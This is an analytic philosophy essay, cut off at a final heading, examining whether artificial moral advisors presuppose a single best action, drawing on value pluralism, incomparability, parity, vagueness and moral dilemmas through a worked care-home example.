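# Moral pluralism and the assumption of a unique optimal action in machine ethics

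## What does a machine assume when it names the morally best action?

Machine ethics is the part of AI ethics that deals with giving machines moral behaviour or ensuring that they have it. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns how people use computers. Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*, and researchers first met at a symposium on the subject in 2005.

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) sorts proposals for moral improvement through AI into three kinds. Some researchers hope for machines that make moral decisions on their own, at a human level. Others would let the machine deliberate while a person makes the final decision. Others prefer a Socratic assistant, a program that improves its user's thinking through dialogue. An artificial moral advisor is of the second kind, software that recommends what a person morally ought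 to do.

Software that names one action as morally best relies on an assumption about the options as well as about the user. It assumes that one option is better than all the others, or that a few tie for best. Philosophers were debating whether this is always true of moral options long before anyone proposed to automate the answer, and much of the debate depends on how many basic values there are.

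### One basic value or several

Value monism is the view that there is one basic value, to which all others reduce. A hedonist, for example, holds that only pleasure is valuable for its own sake, and so has to explain the worth of friendship or knowledge by the pleasure they bring. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to another. When the values are moral, philosophers also call this moral pluralism. The PhilPapers summary *Value Pluralism* classifies utilitarianism as monist, along with Kant's moral theory on some readings. Its pluralist examples include W.D. Ross's theory that there are several basic duties and that nothing unites them.

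According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), pluralism is a claim about what value looks like and is independent of any view about the status of moral truth. It is therefore different from relativism, the view that all value systems are equally true, though the two are easily confused. Pluralism in the sense that matters here also requires more than agreeing that many things are good, which almost everyone does. G.E. Moore thought that many things have value, but that they all have it by possessing different amounts of a single property, goodness. Similarly, a program with separate settings for "safety", "fairness" and "honesty" is not necessarily based on a pluralist theory, because its designer may think of all three as sources of well-being.

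Monism looks like the easier theory to automate. Once the designer knows what the one value is, comparing two options means finding out which has more of it, a difficult but definite task. The pluralist has to explain how basic values relate to one another and how anyone compares them. But pluralism fits better with how choices feel. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can choose rightly and still have reason to regret the rejected option, which is odd if the choice was between more and less of the same thing.

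Accepting monism or pluralism doesn't settle whether there is a best action. Among pluralists, James Griffin denies that a plurality of values makes any options incomparable, while others accept that some options can't be ranked but hold that we can still choose rationally between them. Even if values never trade off against each other, one option may be better than the rest on all of them. Describing the assumption behind an artificial moral advisor more precisely than "monism" does therefore requires looking at an actual design.

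### Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with a person who wants to recycle an empty cup. The person may not know what the cup is made of or whether the contents of a particular bin ever reach a recycling plant, so the cup often ends up in the wrong place. Shoppers who care about fair trade or the treatment of hens face the same problem. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that people fall short of their own moral standards because they lack information, time and attention, and rely on emotions and quick intuitions instead. They suggest that software could make up for these limits.

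The advisor starts with the values, goals and principles that the user wants to live by. A user who can state them enters them directly. Most people have no worked-out moral theory, so the advisor could instead ask what they consider appropriate in various circumstances and derive rules from their answers. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know what that requires in each case could pick a version that a Catholic moral expert had set up.

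Next the software gathers facts, and the criteria determine which facts it needs. It checks menus for a vegetarian and restaurants' treatment of staff for someone who worries about workers' pay. The facts include forecasts, and Giubilini and Savulescu expect software to calculate expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an action's possible outcomes, more reliably than people do. That figure alone would settle the advice for a strict utilitarian, but for anyone else the advice would depend on the "relative weight" of expected utility among the user's other criteria.

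A pool of moral experts would exclude some criteria by setting basic "moral filters", so that the advisor never recommends killing or stealing, for instance. Users could pursue their different goals within those limits. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that killing or stealing is sometimes permissible and perhaps even obligatory. They think such cases are very rare, and accept that the advisor will be unreliable in them as long as users know this.

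The program outputs the option that best meets the user's criteria. It might also show the other options, ranked by how closely they comply.

The philosophical model for this is Roderick Firth's ideal observer. In 1952, Firth proposed explaining moral statements by how an imaginary perfect judge would react. The philosopher Kawall calls Firth's account perhaps the best-known explicit defence of such a theory. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and can consider them all at once. It is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being.

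Giubilini and Savulescu keep some of these traits and loosen others. Their advisor has no emotions to distort its judgement, and it is disinterested unless the user instructs it to favour someone. It is consistent in that it gives the same output whenever it applies the same criteria to the same facts and the same kind of request. They leave normality to the human user. They drop omniscience because a working program cannot consider every fact and needs some test of which facts are morally relevant. They take this test from the user, whereas Firth could not supply one without assuming an answer to the question he was trying to settle, which was what morality is.

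That last change gives the advisor's verdicts their peculiar form. When it tells someone "you ought to do *x*", the full statement is "if these are your principles, then you ought to do *x*". Firth wanted an observer whose judgements made no reference to anyone's own beliefs or likings. Giubilini and Savulescu give this up on purpose, partly because people hold different views about what counts as moral, and partly because advice on any other basis would not respect the user's autonomy. (They are not relativists themselves. They think ethical relativism indefensible, and describe a relativist advisor as a practical first step away from it.)

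With the conditional form, the advisor need not assume that a single action is right for everybody, whatever they believe. But the form still requires that, for each set of principles together with the facts, there is one option the user ought to take. The traits carried over from Firth do not guarantee this, because a perfectly consistent advisor might return the same three unranked options every time.

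### What the charge against it contains

Liu and colleagues, psychologists and philosophers at Edinburgh, point out that the advisor "implicitly assumes" that any morally relevant decision has a "unique and findable" course of action, or else a "manageably small equivalence class" of them. An equivalence class here is a group of options that are morally equally good. They add that the design presupposes that each user has a static moral framework, a single set of values that stays the same across time and situations.

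They argue mainly for the second half of the charge, using evidence from moral psychology, and give the first half little separate argument. They do observe that moral values conflict every day, that a rule such as "avoid racial discrimination" can conflict with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses, and that a programmer would have to specify "quantifiable utility thresholds" to settle such conflicts. They find it unclear how an advisor could do that consistently.

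The charge contains at least six claims. A moral framework here means a set of values or principles together with a way of settling conflicts among them.

1. Some option is optimal, which is to say at least as good as every other available option.
2. All the options are comparable, in the ordinary sense that of any two, either one is better or they are equally good.
3. The best options are few.
4. The advisor can find them with the facts, time and computing power it has.
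5. One framework ranks the options.
6. That framework is stable.

The claim that some option is optimal and the claim that any two options are comparable can fail separately. Suppose that *x* is better than *y* and better than *z*, while nothing ranks *y* against *z*. Then *x* is optimal even though not all the options are comparable, and an advisor that only has to name the best option can ignore the problem. In theory, all options can also be comparable without any being optimal, if for every option there is another that is slightly better. This cannot happen with a finite list of options, provided the ranking is transitive (if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*). So for ordinary decisions, if all options are comparable, at least one is optimal, though a hundred could tie.

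A best option can also exist when the agent choosing cannot identify it. The economist Amartya Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. Sen (2016) remarks in *Reason and Justice* that one of the haystacks was very likely larger or more luscious, so the donkey probably did have a best option.

The fifth and sixth claims concern the user more than the options. Two frameworks may each yield exactly one best action, but not the same one. A single framework may also yield one best action on Monday and another on Friday because the user has changed.

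The charge that Giubilini and Savulescu assume a fixed moral framework seems a little too strong. They expect the advisor to give counterintuitive advice at times, and they want users to revise their principles in response. Their example is a would-be utilitarian who learns that the theory would require him to give half of his income, and who decides to give a third or drops utilitarianism altogether. The advisor could then store the revised criteria for later use. The design therefore needs the user's framework to stay stable only long enough for the advice to fit the person who receives it. Whether people's frameworks are even that stable is a question for psychology.

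The charge seems fair on the first two claims. The leading examples obscure the issue because each uses only one moral criterion: recycling for the cup, animal welfare for the eggs. With one criterion, "the option that best meets my criteria" has a plain meaning. But in the epidemic that Giubilini and Savulescu also discuss, the software would recommend the most effective policy that also complies "to the greatest extent possible" with minimal ethical requirements such as respect for privacy. If a strict quarantine stops the disease soonest but a milder measure intrudes less, "to the greatest extent possible" does not settle how much effectiveness to give up for how much privacy. Giubilini and Savulescu's talk of "relative weight" suggests they think the user's outlook already determines how to trade one value against another. An earlier design, which Liu and colleagues find somewhat more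 realistic, has users rank or weight a list of values themselves.

IBM's Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as a promising precedent, avoided the difficulty by recommending cancer treatments on a single criterion, maximising disease-free survival. This gives a definite best treatment, ties aside, but it did not account for what particular patients valued. Liu and colleagues count this among Watson's failings, along with limited training data and some unsafe recommendations. IBM shelved the project in 2020.

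### Why a ranked list does not help

A machine that shows a ranked list of actions assumes more than one that names only the best action, because it also ranks the options below the top. The list may still be more respectful of users, who can see several options and choose the second or the fifth.

To name a best option out of four, the advisor has to establish that it is at least as good as each of the other three, which takes three comparisons. How those three compare with one another doesn't matter. A full ranking has to place every pair, and four options make six pairs. In general, with *n* options, justifying a best option takes *n* − 1 comparisons and justifying a ranking takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, although transitivity will often settle some of these without a separate comparison. So a ranked list depends on the second claim, that every pair of options is comparable, while a single recommendation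 needs only the first.

Giubilini and Savulescu would order the list by "the degree of compliance" with the user's standards. If the user has only one standard, the software may be able to measure this. But a user might have two standards, such as animal welfare and decent wages. One restaurant serves only vegetarian food but pays its staff badly, while another pays well but buys its meat from intensive farms. To rank one above the other, even in a list that offers both, the software needs a single overall degree of compliance, which it can only get by deciding how much compliance with one standard makes up for a shortfall in the other.

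An advisor could show several options without that commitment if it left them unranked, or ranked them only where it had grounds to. That would be a different design, requiring a looser standard than "best".

### Optimal and undominated

Sen distinguishes an optimal alternative, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no available alternative is better than. Every optimal alternative is maximal, but a maximal alternative may not be optimal if the ranking leaves some pairs unranked. If *x* and *y* are the only alternatives, and neither is better but they are not equally good, then both are maximal and neither is optimal.

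In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two threatened atrocities: the total destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people somewhere else. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as carefully as anyone can without concluding that either choice is at least as good as the other. But Ashraf might still be quite sure that either is better than a third option, such as preventing nothing.

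Dominance is a stricter notion that is useful when several values matter. One option dominates another if it is better on at least one value and no worse on any of the rest. An option is undominated if no other available option dominates it. Dominance is attractive because it only requires comparing options on each value separately, without deciding how much one value counts against another.

For example, a daughter has to decide for her frail father, who wants to stay at home. She values his safety, his autonomy (living as he chooses) and fairness to her family, who will bear the costs. She has four options, and higher scores are better.

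| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Fairness to family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a care home, against his will | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B: no change | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| C: a live-in carer the family can barely afford | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| D: occasional visits | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The scores are invented. Visits could score lower than no change if, for example, a paid service replaced the more regular help he gets now, sent strangers into his house and charged the family.

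B dominates D because it scores one point higher on safety, autonomy and fairness. However the daughter weighs the three, she has no reason in the table to prefer D.

A, B and C are all undominated. A is safer than B, but B does better on autonomy and fairness. A does better than C on safety and fairness but far worse on autonomy. B does better than C on autonomy and fairness but is less safe. D is less safe than all three, so it dominates none of them. Only B dominates D, because D ties with A on fairness and beats it on autonomy, and ties with C on autonomy and beats it on fairness. If B, staying as they are, stopped being possible, D would join A and C as an undominated option, because whether an option is dominated depends on which others are available.

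None of the four options is optimal if we compare them on each value separately and make no trade-offs between values. An optimal option would have to match or beat every other option in every column, so it would need at least 9 for safety, 9 for autonomy and 8 for fairness. Of the three options that survive, A falls short on autonomy and fairness, B on safety, and C on all three.

Suppose the daughter consults the artificial moral advisor. She enters her three values, and the software collects facts about falls, fees and her father's wishes. Suppose also that the experts have installed a filter against moving a competent adult out of his home by force. The filter removes A but leaves two undominated options, B and C, which it does not rank. To choose between them, the advisor needs a way to determine whether four extra points of safety are worth a point of autonomy and five points of fairness.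 The daughter's list of values does not provide this, though her framework might, if she has one that settles such conflicts. Her father might settle them differently. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people close to one another could share the software, so that it takes account of everyone's values. In this family, that would add a second framework before the first had produced a verdict.

The numbers deserve some suspicion, but dominance depends only on their order within each column. If the safety scores were 100, 99, 98 and 1 instead of 9, 7, 3 and 2, every result above would stand. A trade-off between columns also requires the size of the gaps between scores to be meaningful.

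Some philosophers deny that choosing between goods generally requires ranking their values on a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson argues that it requires giving each good its due. A parent who loves several children does not treat them as a total in which one child could make up for another. Williams held that people can weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without translating both into a third kind of thing, and he called the contrary assumption "utterly baseless". He did not explain how such weighing works, which is a serious omission for anyone who has to program it, but if he is right, a daughter could reach a sound judgement that no table of scores represents.

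Even dominance is open to doubt. Ruth Chang argues that the value of a whole can depend on the balance among its parts, so adding pleasure to a life and changing nothing else may not make the life better, because the pleasure is then out of proportion. If so, an option that gains on one value and loses on none is not always better overall. This doubt is weaker for B and D, because B is ahead by the same small margin on all three values and the balance hardly changes.

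If we grant that B is better than D, dominance has settled one of the six comparisons. A monist will expect the other five to have answers too, determined by how much of the one basic value each arrangement produces, and will attribute the daughter's difficulty to ignorance. A pluralist like Griffin may also expect answers. Other pluralists think she could know everything about some pair, perhaps the care home and the live-in carer, and still find that neither is better and that they are not equally good.

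## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equally good?

Pluralism alone does not show that the care home (option A) and the live-in carer (option C) cannot be ranked. The argument that it does starts from the claim that safety and autonomy are distinct basic values, with no further value behind both. It concludes that there is nothing by which to compare an option that does well on safety with one that does well on autonomy. But the claim explains only why the two options are good in different ways, not why things that are good in different ways cannot be compared.

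W.D. Ross was a pluralist who did not draw that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his basic duties are prima facie duties. Such a duty determines what a person must do unless a weightier duty opposes it. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross listed keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not doing harm. He imagined someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could help the victims of an accident instead. The promise still counts for something, but helping is the weightier duty. Ross had no formula for weighing the duties and no complete order of priority among them. He left conflicts to judgement in each case, and he thought that judgement could be mistaken.

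So a daughter who agrees with Ross may face a painful conflict and have no rule for settling it, even though there is still one thing she ought to do. The lack of a rule would frustrate a programmer, who needs one, but it is not evidence that A and C lack a ranking.

### Weak and strong pluralism

Some philosophers try to close the gap in the quick argument with a stronger kind of pluralism. Tucker's *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* distinguishes weak pluralism from strong. If asked to list everything that is good in itself and explain each entry, a hedonist always gives the same reason, that the thing is an episode of pleasure or contains some. A weak pluralist needs at least two reasons, perhaps pleasure for some entries and beauty for others, but means the same thing by "good" throughout. Moore counts as a weak pluralist even though he believes in a single property of goodness. Strong pluralists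 believe that there are several kinds of goodness, so that a pleasure and a piece of wisdom are not good in the same sense.

Weak pluralism allows a complete ranking, because safety and autonomy could be two sources of the same goodness, and one arrangement could contain more of it than another. Strong pluralists usually also hold that values are incommensurable, meaning they lack a common measure. John Kekes, for example, finds no highest value for ranking the others and no medium for expressing them all. Michael Stocker takes "plural values" and "incommensurable values" to mean much the same thing.

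In Tucker's reconstruction, strong pluralists argue that a scale for two irreducible kinds of goodness would have to measure two distinct qualities at once, like a single scale for heat and intelligence. They also argue that any comparison between the two kinds would require some further value by which to compare them, and they deny that there is one.

The second step is doubtful. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in June 2025, pluralism alone does not entail that any options are incommensurable. They report that Ruth Chang rejects the assumption that two goods are comparable only if they have some evaluative property in common. A monist could also end up with incomparable options. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as in quantity, and a difference in quality might make two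 pleasures impossible to rank. (Whether Mill really was a monist is open to question.)

### Berlin, Raz and the missing common measure

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces one modern use of "incommensurable" to Isaiah Berlin, who applied it to basic values that people cannot fully realise together. For example, learning the truth about a spouse's infidelity can destroy a person's happiness, and justice may require punishing a criminal when mercy would mean forgiving them. Berlin concluded that a political ideology built around a single value will sacrifice the others.

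The daughter cannot give her father both the care home's safety and the autonomy he has now. Chang calls this incompatibility, which is weaker than incomparability because options that can't be had together can still be compared. For example, a shopper who can't afford both a coat and shoes may know which she needs more.

Other philosophers object to a common unit. Kant distinguished things with a price from things with a dignity, and Aristotle denied that money measures all value. If they are right, a government cannot decide on workplace safety rules by measuring the lives saved and the cost of new equipment in the same unit. Chang describes a related worry that if one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, our attitudes to losing them should differ only in degree.

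But lacking a common unit does not make two things incomparable either. The diagonal of a square is plainly longer than its side, although the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses how the two lengths relate. Similarly, someone can rank goods by importance without being able to say how much more important each is than the next. One of the daughter's options could therefore be better than another even if the lack of a unit prevented her from adding up the scores in her table.

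Joseph Raz gives a more direct reason, using the example of a stranger who offers someone a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because being a companion requires refusing to weigh companionship against money. He does not think companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and Raz denies this. He thinks such a person has chosen a kind of life that may be fulfilling in other ways but excludes that sort of companionship.

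Chang objects that incommensurability then depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. Raz's argument is also limited to relationships that involve such a refusal. It might apply to a daughter who would name a price for overriding her father's wishes, but it is harder to see how it applies to a health ministry weighing a quarantine against privacy.

Elizabeth Anderson argues more broadly that a comparison has no truth value if making it serves no practical purpose. Ranking every work of art in the world would be an example. But Chang replies that people sometimes need to compare such goods, and the daughter needs to compare her options.

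### The small-improvement argument

The argument that now dominates the debate, which Chang named the small-improvement argument, doesn't depend on what any particular value is like. Raz compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better-paid version of one should be better than the other, and that seems wrong. Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also gave versions of the argument, and Duncan Luce published a similar one about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

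Suppose the advisor's experts have not ruled out the care home, A, and the daughter has weighed it against C for weeks without finding either option better. The home then lowers its fee by ten pounds a month, which raises its fairness score from 7 to 7.1. This cheaper version is A+.

1. A is not better than C, and C is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C.
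5. So A and C are not equally good.

So neither option is better, and they are not equally good, which is what "incomparable" means here. The encyclopedia calls such options "incommensurable" and uses "incomparable" only for pairs with no positive relation between them.

The reasoning is valid as long as "at least as good as" is transitive and "X is better than Y" means that X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. Critics therefore have to reject a premise. A+ is better than A on fairness and equal to it on safety and autonomy, so few would dispute that it is better overall. The two claims that an option is *not* better than C are more open to doubt.

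The argument also provides a test of whether someone regards two options as equally good. If two boxes contain the same amount of money, adding ten pounds to one settles which to take. Similarly, if the daughter would choose the care home as soon as the fee fell by ten pounds, she had probably been treating A and C as tied. If she would be just as torn as before, she had not been treating them as tied.

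A program that adds the scores would get this wrong. A and C both total 18, so the program would report a tie and then recommend A+ over C because A+ scores a tenth of a point higher.

### Why incomparable options are not a tie

If the small-improvement argument succeeds, the small equivalence class that Liu and colleagues mention does not help an advisor that finds no single best action. Unlike being equally good, incomparability is not transitive, so it does not sort options into equivalence classes. In that argument, A is incomparable with C, and C with A+, but A+ is better than A.

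Suppose a program groups two options whenever neither is better. It groups A with C and C with A+, so all three end up together. If it then picks at random, it will sometimes choose A, which sends the father to the same care home as A+ at a higher price. Removing A avoids that mistake but leaves C and A+, which are still not equally good. How a machine could reasonably choose between them is a separate problem.

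### Four explanations

Raz accepts that neither option is better, that they aren't equal, and that there is nothing more to discover about how they compare. Some people resist this view because it seems to leave the daughter without guidance, but Raz thinks that reasons can support both options and justify choosing either.

Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She had already argued in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang, 1997) that any two bearers of value can be compared, and that things can compare in more ways than people commonly suppose. She thinks that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative.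 But we can compare them, because both were clearly more creative than a bad sculptor.

Chang argues for this with a chain of small changes. A care home could be so filthy and understaffed that C is clearly better. It could then be improved one detail at a time until it is as good as A. The original home was comparable with C, and Chang thinks a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So A and C are comparable too and, given the small-improvement argument, they must be on a par.

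The weak point in Chang's argument is the principle about small changes. If one small improvement could never turn a home that is worse than C into one that isn't, the same chain of steps would prove that even the best care home in the country is worse than C. Chang needs a reason to trust the principle for comparability when we cannot trust it for "worse".

James Griffin and Parfit suggested that two things can be "roughly equal". A poet and a novelist competing for a prize might be roughly equal, so that a slightly better poet would still not beat the novelist. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may reasonably prefer either. This makes parity less mysterious, although the analysis also allows for fifteen logically possible relations between two options, not all of which need occur.

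John Broome thinks some options are hard to compare because the word "better" is vague, much as "bald" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), an earlier version of the same entry, describes how he sets up the problem. C is a fixed standard, and a series of care homes runs from one that is clearly worse than C to one that is clearly better. The homes in the middle zone are hard to compare with C. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that one of these homes is better than C, or that C is better than it, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. If the homes were incomparable with C, both claims would be false. The zone may be wide, and what falls inside it may matter a great deal.

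He supports this with what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose there is a zone of true incomparability. Its upper edge should be blurred, so for some home it should be false that C is better, and neither true nor false that the home is better. But the principle implies that this home is better, which is a contradiction. So a zone of incomparability would need perfectly sharp edges. Since comparisons like this are obviously vague, Broome concludes that there is no such zone.

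Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, agree with him about vagueness but give a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. So the statue would contain some of the crown but not all of it, which nobody believes.

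Broome's diagnosis may still be right without his principle. Its defenders argue that everyone already accepts vagueness, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need incomparability or a fourth relation. However, Silk reports in *Comparative Vagueness* that linguists often assume "tall" is vague but "taller than" is not. This assumption is plausible for height, where a single measurement determines who is taller, but less plausible for goodness, which depends on several things.

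Chang's objection appeals to how the cases feel. We can arbitrarily decide to call a borderline bald man bald and no question remains, but Chang thinks a real question would remain if we arbitrarily decided that the clarinettist's career is better. Dorr and colleagues reply that whether a career is *good* is also vague, and that borderline cases of a good career feel no more open to arbitrary decision than comparisons between careers do. The feeling Chang describes therefore does not tell us whether a case is vague.

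Finally, a complete ranking may exist without our knowing it. The small-improvement argument would then fail at its first step, because the daughter's inability to tell which option is better does not show that neither is. Suppose C is in fact much better than A. The ten pounds would not change which is better, and a daughter who didn't know that C was better would be as torn as before.

In this example her ignorance would have to be about how much safety, autonomy and fairness count, because the scores already account for falls and fees. But Parfit thought that the imprecision he had in mind is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Philosophers who believe in an unknown ranking have to explain what makes it correct. A monist can answer that the ranking depends on how much of the one basic value each option has. A pluralist has a harder time explaining why six points of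 autonomy should be worth an exact amount of safety and fairness when nobody could find out what that amount is.

The last two explanations may not be fully separate. Some philosophers think that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, and that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. If so, "better" also has a precise boundary, and we don't know where it is.

### The case for full comparability

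Dorr and colleagues defend Comparability, the very general claim that if it makes sense to assess two things for how good, funny or healthy they are, one is at least as good, funny or healthy as the other. They think this is part of the logic of comparison, like the transitivity of "better".

Their first argument is about inferences that people make without hesitation, such as the one from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better." If the two papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false, so the inference would be invalid. But this kind of inference seems valid for any adjective, including ones like "good" that depend on many considerations.

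An opponent might reply that anyone who uses "as good as" to compare two things assumes that they are comparable, just as anyone who says "Ryan's Ferrari might be in the garage" assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Taylor's paper might be better than Kyle's". Someone who knows that Ryan has no car will object to the sentence about the Ferrari. But it would be bizarre to object to the sentence about the papers by asking why the speaker assumes that one paper is at least as good as the other.

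Their second argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which is that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. In the same long line of care homes, each is very slightly better than the one before. The first is not a good arrangement for the father and the last is, so somewhere in the line a home that isn't good is followed by one that is. If small improvements so rarely make incomparable options comparable, there should be some form of care at home that is incomparable with both of these neighbours. But if that care is good, the principle makes it better than the home that isn't good, and if it is not good, the principle makes the good home better than it. Either way, it cannot be incomparable with both.

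A believer in incomparability could insist that hard cases never involve one option that is good and another that is not. But the same problem arises for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", and Dorr and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to rule out such cases for every one of these terms. The remaining response is to reject Strong Monotonicity, as Johan Gustafsson does for "good". Risberg and Carlsson (2024) also defend incomparability against arguments based on this principle.

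Dorr and colleagues argue that we don't accept the principle only because we think of clear cases, such as an excellent home and a terrible one. They point out that the general statement "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy" sounds just as obvious, though it covers the unclear cases too. I think this is their best argument, because denying the principle would mean accepting that some good arrangement is no better than one that isn't good. However, they rely on classical logic to conclude that there is a point in the line at which homes become good, and philosophers who reject that logic for vague words can reject this step.

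Dorr and colleagues also try to explain why the small-improvement argument is so convincing. People say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, meaning only that he is not definitely one or the other. Similarly, "neither career is better" may mean only that neither is definitely better. They notice that philosophers who defend incomparability tend to hedge, writing that there are no "precise truths" about a case or that the answer is "perhaps not clear". They add that the argument would also count against ordinary remarks. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that, if so, one more term of teaching would have made one CV better.

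It is less clear whether usage can settle a question about value. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use Comparability to argue for controversial conclusions about preference, confidence and choice, and they accept that opponents may treat these conclusions as further reasons to reject it. Even if Comparability is true, it guarantees only that A is better, C is better, or they are equally good, and it gives the daughter no way to find out which.

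The claim also does not cover every relation a programmer might use. Dorr and colleagues exclude phrases that join several adjectives. One book can be more edifying than another but less entertaining, so neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dominance joins the daughter's three values in the same way, so an advisor that compares options only by dominance will leave A and C unranked even if Comparability is true of "better".

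### Putting the options in a list

Suppose an advisor has to rank C and two care homes, A and A+, from best to worst. It should put A+ above A, which leaves five places for C: above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A.

If Raz is right about this case, all five rankings are false. The advisor could truthfully report that A+ is better than A and that C is neither better nor worse than either, but this would not be a ranking of all three options.

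If Chang is right, a list of this kind is wrong for the same reason, but the advisor could still tell the daughter that C is on a par with both care homes, provided that its software does not treat parity as a tie. Chang thinks the difference between parity and incomparability affects what a person may choose, because a choice needs a positive relation between the options to justify it, which parity provides and incomparability does not.

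If "better" is vague, the advisor could adopt one precise meaning and apply it to every pair. Its list would never put A above A+, and nobody could show that C was definitely in the wrong place. But the list would be more exact than the daughter's own idea of what is better. Another advisor could adopt a different precise meaning and reverse A and C, and neither advisor would have made a definite mistake.

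If there is a correct ranking and we just don't know it, only one of the five places is correct, and the advisor may well get it wrong. It could give probabilities instead of a definite order, but they would be hard to check, because a program trained on people's answers to hard cases would learn to predict the guesses of people who don't know the ranking either.

An advisor that names only the best option could avoid ranking C if leaving things as they are (option B) were better than the other three. But the father would score six points lower on safety under B than in the care home, and whether his greater autonomy makes up for that is the same kind of question.

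## Is there always exactly one right action?

Even if the daughter could rank all four care arrangements from best to worst, she would still need to know which of them she may choose. Perhaps only the best is permissible, but others might be too. Some philosophers also think that in the worst cases every option is wrong, including the best.

### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to avenge him and fight forces he regarded as evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her only consolation. Staying would certainly help her, while joining the fight would serve a much larger cause but might achieve nothing. He believed he had a duty to do each.

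A moral dilemma is a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds the condition that neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's *Republic*, someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. The borrower ought to return it and ought to protect people from harm, but protecting people is clearly more important, so this conflict is not a dilemma.

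Perhaps the student's only problem is that he doesn't know how much difference he would make to the war. If he knew he would make a real difference, he should go, and if he knew he would make almost none, he should stay. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) calls such cases epistemic dilemmas. Any option might turn out to be wrong, but at least one of them isn't. An advisor with good forecasts could resolve many of these dilemmas.

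In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children may live, that she must choose which, and that both will die if she refuses. The dispute is about whether she can choose at all without doing wrong. Better forecasts would not help her, and neither would ranking moral principles, because the same principle supports saving each child. The difficulty also isn't that she can't compare the options, which may be exactly equally bad.

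Sophie's case would be a prohibition dilemma, in which every option is forbidden. The student's case would be an obligation dilemma, in which more than one option is obligatory. Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles of deontic logic (the logic of "ought") may rule out obligation dilemmas but not prohibition dilemmas.

### How opponents derive a contradiction

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. Yet "he ought to fight" and "he ought to stay" do not contradict each other, even if he can't do both. To get a contradiction, opponents of dilemmas need two more principles. The first, agglomeration, is that if a person ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both. The second is that "ought" implies "can", which means nobody has a duty to do what he is unable to do.

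Let *a* be joining the fight and *b* be staying with his mother.

1. He ought to do *a*.
2. He ought to do *b*.
3. He cannot do both *a* and *b*.
4. He ought to do both *a* and *b* (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration).
5. It is not the case that he ought to do both *a* and *b* (from 3, because "ought" implies "can").

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Since he cannot do both, anyone who accepts the two principles must conclude that he lacks at least one of the duties, though the argument does not establish which one.

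Another derivation is harder to resist, according to the encyclopedia. It assumes that if a person ought to do something, he also ought to bring about whatever doing it brings about. Staying means not fighting, so if the student ought to stay, he ought not to fight. But he also ought to fight, which makes fighting both obligatory and forbidden. Few defenders of dilemmas accept that an action can be both, so they commonly reject this principle. An old puzzle gives them some support. The Good Samaritan ought to help the robbed traveller, and he can do so only if someone has robbed the traveller, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to have done so.

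### What Williams gives up

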